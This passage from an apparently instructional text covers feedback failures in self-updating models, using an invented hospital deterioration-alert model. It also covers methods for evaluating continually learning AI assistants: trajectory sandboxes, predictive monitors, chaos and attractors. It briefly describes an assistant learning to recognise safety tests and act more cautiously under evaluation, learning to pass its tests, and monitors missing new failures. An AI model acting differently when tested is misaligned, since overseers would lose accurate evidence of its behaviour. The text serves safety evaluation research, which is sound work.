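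Changes in use can also make a division out of date. If students start pasting whole manuals into the chat, a conversation might reach 50,000 tokens. The slow block would then update 50 times, so an entry listing it as constant would be wrong.

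## Testing a complete specification against the running system

A specification can fail even when every entry in it is correct. The example here is a model that warns nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate, meaning to have a cardiac arrest or need an emergency transfer to intensive care. The hospital, the model and all its numbers are invented.

### An invented hospital alert model

| Field | Entry |
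|---|---|
| Environment | Adults on the general wards, about 1,000 new patients a week, of whom about 100 would deteriorate without early treatment |
| Inputs | Each patient's vital signs on arrival, and whether the patient deteriorated within 48 hours |
| Structures | The predicted risk for each of two groups: the 200 patients a week with worrying vital signs, and the other 800 |
| Update rule | Every Sunday, set each group's risk to the share of its patients in memory who deteriorated |
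| Memory | Last week's records |
| Limits | The two groups and the alert threshold of 15% stay fixed, and a new version must predict last week's outcomes at least as accurately as the old one |
| Success criterion | The fewest deteriorations a week, averaged over a year, with at most 250 alerts a week |

For one week before launch, the hospital records outcomes without showing any alerts. Of the 200 patients with worrying vital signs, 80 deteriorate (40%), and so do 20 of the other 800 (2.5%). The model starts with these two risk estimates and flags all 200 patients in the first group because 40% is above the threshold. Nurses treat them early and prevent 60 of the 80 expected deteriorations. The records now show 20 deteriorations among 200 flagged patients, or 10%, although the risk without treatment is still 40%.

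On Sunday the update replaces 40% with 10%. That is below the threshold, so in week 2 the model shows no alerts, nobody gets early treatment, and 80 of the 200 patients deteriorate. The next update restores 40%, and the alerts return in week 3. The model therefore shows alerts only every other week.

Keeping more records makes this rarer without preventing it. The table gives the predicted risk for the first group under three memory rules:

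| Week | Last week only | Last two weeks | All past weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 10%, no alerts | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 40% | 10%, no alerts | 20% |
| 4 | 10%, no alerts | 25% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 25% | 16% |
| 6 | 10%, no alerts | 10%, no alerts | 15% |
| 7 | 40% | 25% | 14.3%, no alerts |
| 8 | 10%, no alerts | 25% | 17.5% |

With a two-week memory, the alerts stop every third week. With all past weeks, suppose that k of the n recorded weeks had no alerts. The predicted risk, in percent, is then

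(40k + 10(n − k)) / n = 10 + 30k/n

This stays at or above 15 as long as at least one week in six had no alerts, so the alerts stop about every sixth week. In practice, random variation would make the pattern less regular.

In a week with alerts, 40 patients deteriorate: 20 despite treatment and 20 whom the model didn't flag. In a week without alerts, 100 deteriorate. The average is 70 a week with one week of memory, 60 with two and 50 with all past weeks. If the hospital had frozen the model's first version, the average would be 40.

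A long history can also hide the problem. If the hospital had collected a full year of records before launch and kept them all, the alerts would first stop in week 262, about five years later and long after any trial would have ended.

The environment, inputs, memory and update-rule entries were each correct. About 100 patients a week would have deteriorated untreated, the outcomes reached the model accurately, the memory held what it was supposed to, and the update calculated the right percentage. They failed together because the environment entry describes risk without treatment, while the inputs report what happened after treatment, and the update used the second to estimate the first. Marking deterioration as "influenced" would have been a useful warning, but someone has to follow the numbers through all four fields to see the two-week cycle.

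The acceptance gate in the limits field didn't help either, because the version that stops the alerts has half the error on the hospital's own test. On the 200 flagged patients in week 1, the old prediction of 40% has a mean squared error of 0.18, and the new prediction of 10% has a mean squared error of 0.09.

### Clinical models that change their own training data

Mathematically, this is a case of performative prediction. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse repeated updates of a medical risk score. Let ρ be the score for a given type of patient. Doctors do more for patients with higher scores, so the risk that the next model learns is a decreasing function h of the current score:

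ρ_{next} = h(ρ)

If h is smooth, it has exactly one point where the score predicts its own effect. When the slope of h at that point is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start at that point. If the response is gentle enough, the scores settle. The invented hospital has an abrupt threshold, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but its scores alternate in the same way.

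As with the shop's sell-out forecast, scores that settle don't guarantee a good result. Suppose each percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by half a point, starting from 40%. The scores settle at about 27%, which is accurate, but the first model's inaccurate score of 40% had led doctors to intervene enough to lower the risk to 20%. Liley and colleagues also prove that a better method of fitting the model can appear to perform worse once interventions affect the data, so a hospital might reject an improvement. For these reasons, they considered the FDA's 2019 proposal to allow updates under performance monitoring "potentially seriously flawed".

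Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems. The researchers set a model that predicts deaths so that it flagged 90% of the patients who died. They then retrained it once on data that its use had affected, under various assumptions about how often doctors acted on predictions and how well the treatment worked. The model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%.

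Using one model can also spoil the data for another. The death model lost 8% to 15% specificity when it was built after a model for kidney injury was already in use. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death that would have followed, so the records no longer show the original relationship between symptoms and death. A specification for the alert model should therefore name the other models whose predictions affect its patients.

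The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reports an experiment with MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Repeated updates could raise the false positive rate even while a standard measure of accuracy looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone, just as more history helps in the invented hospital.

These studies simulated doctors' responses, so they show what can happen rather than how often it does. SPARRA, a score used in Scotland to predict who will need emergency hospital admission within a year, carries the same risk in practice. Public Health Scotland has calculated version 3 every month for almost the whole population since 2012/13, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency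 admission*, trained version 4 on records from 2013 to 2018. If doctors had used version 3 to protect some high-risk patients, version 4 could have learned to rate such patients as low risk.

They suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly reduces accuracy. In the invented hospital, the displayed risk would stay at 40% and the alerts would continue. But the displayed risk could never fall below the old version's prediction, even if the patients really became safer.

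### Repairing the specification

The alert model needs to estimate what would happen to a patient without early treatment, so the inputs must include records of who received an alert, who was treated, when and how. The update rule must use these records to estimate untreated risk, and the gate must test that estimate instead of last week's raw outcomes.

If the hospital knows how well the treatment works, the correction is simple. Early treatment prevents 75% of deteriorations, so

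untreated risk = recorded risk among treated patients / (1 − share prevented) = 10% / 0.25 = 40%

The result depends heavily on the assumed share. At 90% the formula gives an untreated risk of 100%, and at 30% it gives 14.3%, which would stop the alerts again. The hospital therefore needs good evidence about the treatment from outside the model's records.

Comparing treated and untreated patients can mislead, because doctors don't choose whom to treat at random. Suppose they treat 150 of the 200 flagged patients, including 75 of the 80 who would deteriorate without treatment. Of the 50 untreated patients, only five deteriorate, so a model trained on those 50 would again estimate a risk of 10%. Correcting for this would require records of everything that influenced the doctors' choices, even a nurse's impression that someone looked unwell.

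Random selection avoids the problem. Liley, Emerson and colleagues suggest keeping a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. In a variant for this hospital, the software could withhold alerts for a random 5% of flagged patients, or ten a week. After ten weeks, the hospital would have data on 100 such patients, and the standard error of the estimated untreated risk would be about 4.9 percentage points. But if none of the ten gets early treatment, three more patients would deteriorate each week, or about 156 a year. An ethics committee might well refuse, and it would be right to ask first whether there was a less harmful way to get the evidence.

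Some of that evidence can be collected before launch. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model that predicts length of stay on 1,052 admissions over six months without showing clinicians the predictions, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. A similar period would give the alert model a baseline without adding risk to patients, because its predictions couldn't affect their care. The baseline would become less useful as patients and treatments changed, and it couldn't be used to tell whether a later fall in risk was due to changes in the patients or to the alerts.

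### A test for each field

The hospital can test every entry on a copy of the system or on saved records, except for the full comparison with a frozen version.

| Field | Test | Expected result if the entry is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Simulate the same patients with and without early treatment | The model learns the same untreated risk from both |
| Inputs | Trace 50 deteriorations from the ward's charts to the training data | All 50 arrive with the right label |
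| Structures | Freeze the declared parts and replay last month's patients | Every patient gets the same risk as before |
| Update rule | Restore last Sunday's files and run the update again | The same new version |
| Memory | Delete a record, retrain, and compare with a run that never had it | The same predictions |
| Limits | Submit a deliberately worse version | The gate rejects it |
| Success criterion | Compare the learning system with a frozen version | Fewer deteriorations with learning |

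The environment test would have exposed the fault before launch. The original model learns a value of 10% from treated patients and 40% from untreated ones, so it is adapting to treatment as well as to illness. A simulation can still miss whatever its designers left out, such as the possibility that nurses start to ignore alerts once there are too many.

Even if all 50 deteriorations reached the training data correctly, the model would still stop its alerts. A prevented deterioration leaves no event to trace. The staff therefore also have to trace treatments from the medication records, and they will still miss any that nobody recorded. If they find no errors in a sample of 50, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%.

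Replaying old patient records through the system can reveal a part that the specification omits. For example, the software might fill in a missing blood pressure with the average from recent patients. That average changes every day, so the same record could get a different risk estimate in June than in May. The replay won't reveal this if all the saved records have complete measurements.

Rerunning the update should reproduce the invented model exactly, because the update only calculates two percentages. Larger models are harder to reproduce. The Scottish team had to retrain SPARRA in a different secure computing environment. It reproduced the prepared data perfectly but not the training, because the software versions and the division of the data differed, so it compared accuracy and calibration instead. For a model whose training involves randomness, the staff should repeat the update several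 times to learn how much the results normally vary. A perfect match shows only that the staff described the rule correctly, since even the flawed rule gives 10% every time.

The memory test has a subtler gap, because a record can also affect the data collected after it. Suppose the hospital keeps all past weeks. By week 6 it has records of 1,200 patients in the first group, of whom 180, or exactly 15%, deteriorated. Deleting one of the 180 before that week's update lowers the figure to 14.9%, so the alerts stop, about 60 more patients deteriorate, and their outcomes enter the training data. If the staff instead delete the record later and retrain on the remaining data, those data still reflect a week with alerts. To match the result of the earlier deletion, the staff would need to simulate how the patients' care would have changed, which goes further than removing a record's trace from the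 weights.

A suitable bad version for the limits test predicts a risk of 1% for everyone and never shows an alert. On the week 1 records, its average squared error is 0.039, compared with 0.056 for the launch version, so the original gate accepts it. A gate that used untreated patients from before launch would reject it, because its error on the first group would be 0.39, compared with 0.24 for the launch version. A gate that rejects this version might still accept one with a less obvious fault, such as failing only for patients with one rare disease.

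Comparing the learning model with a frozen version tests the success criterion directly, but only one of the two can decide whether a given patient is treated. The hospital could assign each version to different wards, as long as each learning model trained only on its own wards' records. The comparison would have to run for more than six weeks, because with all past weeks in memory, the learning model performs just as well as the frozen one for the first six.

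A specification can also be tested on old records, which takes fewer resources. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* uses six years of data to compare models that predict which emergency patients will be admitted. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above one who wasn't admitted.

| Version | Average score |
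|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.875 |
| Retrained every six months | 0.893 |
| Retrained every three months | 0.892 |

Retraining gave a small benefit, and retraining more often added nothing. But the predictions had no influence on these past patients, so the comparison can't detect feedback. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) makes the same point about alerts. No alerts fired in the historical data, so without further assumptions the data can only bound how many bad outcomes alerts would have prevented.

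The alert model's ranking score is misleading. It is 0.83 in a week without alerts and 0.66 in a week with them, because treatment prevents many of the outcomes that the model correctly predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model can keep its accuracy after launch and still cause harm, and that a fall in its ability to separate patients may be a sign of benefit. The hospital should compare the number of deteriorations between weeks with and without alerts, and use the ranking score only to investigate why that number changed.

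### Why evaluations of assistants expire

The frozen-version test is easier for an AI assistant, because a test can give the same task to two copies. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, describes Continual Learning Bench, which runs each system through a sequence of related tasks twice. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it is reset before every task. The gain on task t is the difference in reward:

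g_t = r_t(with experience) − r_t(reset)

This separates learning from initial ability. If one assistant scores 85% with or without its experience, and another improves from 60% to 70% with experience, only the second has learned anything useful, although the first still scores higher. In the initial results, leaving past experience in the context earned the highest total reward, ahead of more elaborate memory systems. The sequences were of medium length, so longer ones might favour the other systems.

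The benchmark also changes its environments partway through, for instance by renaming columns in a database. Some systems lost useful feedback, while others disregarded new evidence. One system had a notepad but disregarded relevant study definitions because it misattributed them to a different study.

A good result on such a test applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that an evaluation of a continually learning system has a "half-life". If each day of learning had a 1% chance of invalidating a result, that result would have about a 50% chance of still being valid after 69 days. Nobody knows the real rate, and it could change suddenly after an unusual week.

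In an example from the Initiative, a coding assistant learns from security researchers who have legitimate reasons to discuss vulnerabilities. It gradually gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities, so the results of its original capability test are out of date. It might also learn to recognize the formal wording of safety tests and behave more cautiously in them than with ordinary users.

Evaluators can test more often, but an assistant that learns from its tests may learn to pass them. Testing a copy and then discarding it avoids this, but doesn't help if the assistant has already learned from other sources to recognize tests. Scale is also a problem, because if a million users each have their own version that updates daily, there are a million new versions to test each day.

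Monitors for a deployed system can also become outdated. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers set up these monitors using the version of the system they release. As the assistant changes, a monitor may raise alarms about inputs the assistant has learned to handle, or miss a new kind of failure.

### Evaluating a trajectory

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a system's behaviour changes as it learns. They summarize the system after turn t of session s in a behavioural profile b_{s,t}, which covers its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests). They record the facts it has memorized and the tools it can use separately, because a single stored password can matter a great deal without changing any general capability or propensity.

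They want evaluators to map the profiles a system could reach, with the probability of each, and to forecast which profile a particular deployed copy is heading toward. The map matters more for ordinary use because it shows how often normal experience leads to a bad profile. The forecast matters more when the concern is an attack, since it may reveal that someone is steering the system.

To draw the map, evaluators would build a trajectory sandbox, where copies of the system learn over many sessions under controlled conditions. The copies could learn from scripts, from simulated users who react to the system, or from tasks the system chooses itself. At regular intervals, the sandbox would pause learning and measure the profile.

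The hospital model shows why the simulated users have to react. Replaying a fixed set of old records would never show the alerts stopping every second week, since those patients' outcomes don't depend on the model. Simulated patients who benefit from treatment would reveal the problem by week 2. Evaluators also have to measure often enough, because if they looked only in odd-numbered weeks, they would find the alerts working every time. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2022) measured performance throughout training and found temporary forgetting that end-of-task tests miss.

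A predictive monitor would then learn from the sandbox's results. Each training example combines the system's state, the experience that followed and the profile measured afterwards. Given a deployed assistant's state and its likely future experience, the monitor might forecast a 20% chance that the assistant's refusal rate for dangerous requests will fall below 95% within 30 sessions. If the monitor is well calibrated, the rate should fall below 95% in about 20 of every 100 cases given that forecast. The monitor should also flag when an assistant is becoming harder to predict.

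This proposal is sensible because it can cover far more versions than direct testing. But it depends on how well the sandbox represents real use. If simulated users are less varied than real ones, the monitor could be accurate in every sandbox test and still fail after release.

### Chaos and hidden attractors

Forecasting works best when small differences between two copies of a system stay small. In a chaotic system, they grow exponentially:

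d_t ≈ d₀ · e^{λt}

Here d₀ is the initial difference, d_t the difference at time t, and λ the Lyapunov exponent, which gives the rate of growth. If a difference of 0.001 in some measure of behaviour doubles with every session, it reaches about 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten sessions. Weather forecasts have this limitation even though the physics is well understood.

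Pacchiardi and colleagues think that chaos is plausible at all three levels of continual learning, since processing a context, managing memories and updating weights can all be highly nonlinear. Making outputs random doesn't remove the difficulty, because random systems can also amplify small differences. A small change can also have a large effect without chaos. In the hospital example, deleting one record moved the predicted risk across the threshold and changed the care of 200 patients.

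A different obstacle to mapping is that a learning system may have several attractors, regions of behaviour that nearby trajectories move towards and tend to stay in. For example, an assistant with mostly cautious notes may retrieve those notes, give cautious answers and write more cautious notes. If it starts with a few reckless notes, it might become more reckless instead. User feedback can strengthen either tendency.

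If every sandbox run starts in the same region, the evaluators learn nothing about the other regions. Suppose one history in 1,000 leads to a dangerous attractor. Then 300 runs with randomly chosen histories have a 74% chance of missing it, and the evaluators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. An attacker can search for such a history deliberately instead of relying on chance.

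A system can have either problem without the other. A few runs can reveal either one, but ruling it out requires knowledge of states that nobody has tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend designing systems that are easier to evaluate. Besides contractive updates and circuit-breakers, they suggest gated adaptation, which stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable. Developers also need to be careful about giving a system a drive to explore, which may take it to states that evaluators would otherwise miss but also makes it more sensitive to small differences. A drive to avoid surprises makes behaviour steadier but may keep the system in a bad attractor.

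### Objections and later experiments

The most serious objection is that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this is possible, but that only experiments can show it. Their reply is a good reason to start the experiments, but it doesn't justify relying on forecasts before the results are in.

The paper argues that existing output filters aren't enough, because they may miss a newly learned capability or catch it too late. This is plausible, particularly for harm that builds up over many harmless-looking answers, but the paper doesn't measure how often filters would fail. It recommends keeping them for things like toxic language, whose definition doesn't change as the system learns.

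Another objection is that developers already explore possible behaviour through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and by training test copies before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but say these methods usually ignore what each copy will experience after release. The older practice of running every test after every learning step is also impractical, because a general-purpose assistant has too many tasks and too many personal versions. Finally, some argue that pre-deployment testing is already hopeless because users can build new kinds of agent around any model. The reply is that these agents often learn from context or stored notes, so they need the same kind of evaluation.

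Experiments published since then address parts of the problem. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), researchers compared pairs of nearly identical runs in which language models reasoned step by step. In about 90% of pairs, the runs stayed close for a while and then suddenly jumped apart. This is evidence of sensitivity within a single run, but it doesn't show that differences persist or grow across months of learning. The researchers also couldn't reliably estimate the overall Lyapunov exponent, because text moves in discrete steps from one token to the next. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines a version of the exponent over a limited number of steps, which is more practical to measure:

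λ_K = (1/K) · ln(d_K / d₀)

*ContinualDrive* (2026) evaluates successive weight updates to a deployed driving planner, which decides where a car should go. It scores each update against the original version, counts the individual cases that get worse and reports the worst stage. It also repeats the training with a different random seed to distinguish the effect of update order from ordinary variation. The results can depend on whether the test compares the planner's output with recorded driving or lets the simulated car carry out the plan. This supports testing in sandboxes that respond to the system's actions, although a driving planner has a much narrower range of behaviour than a general-purpose assistant.
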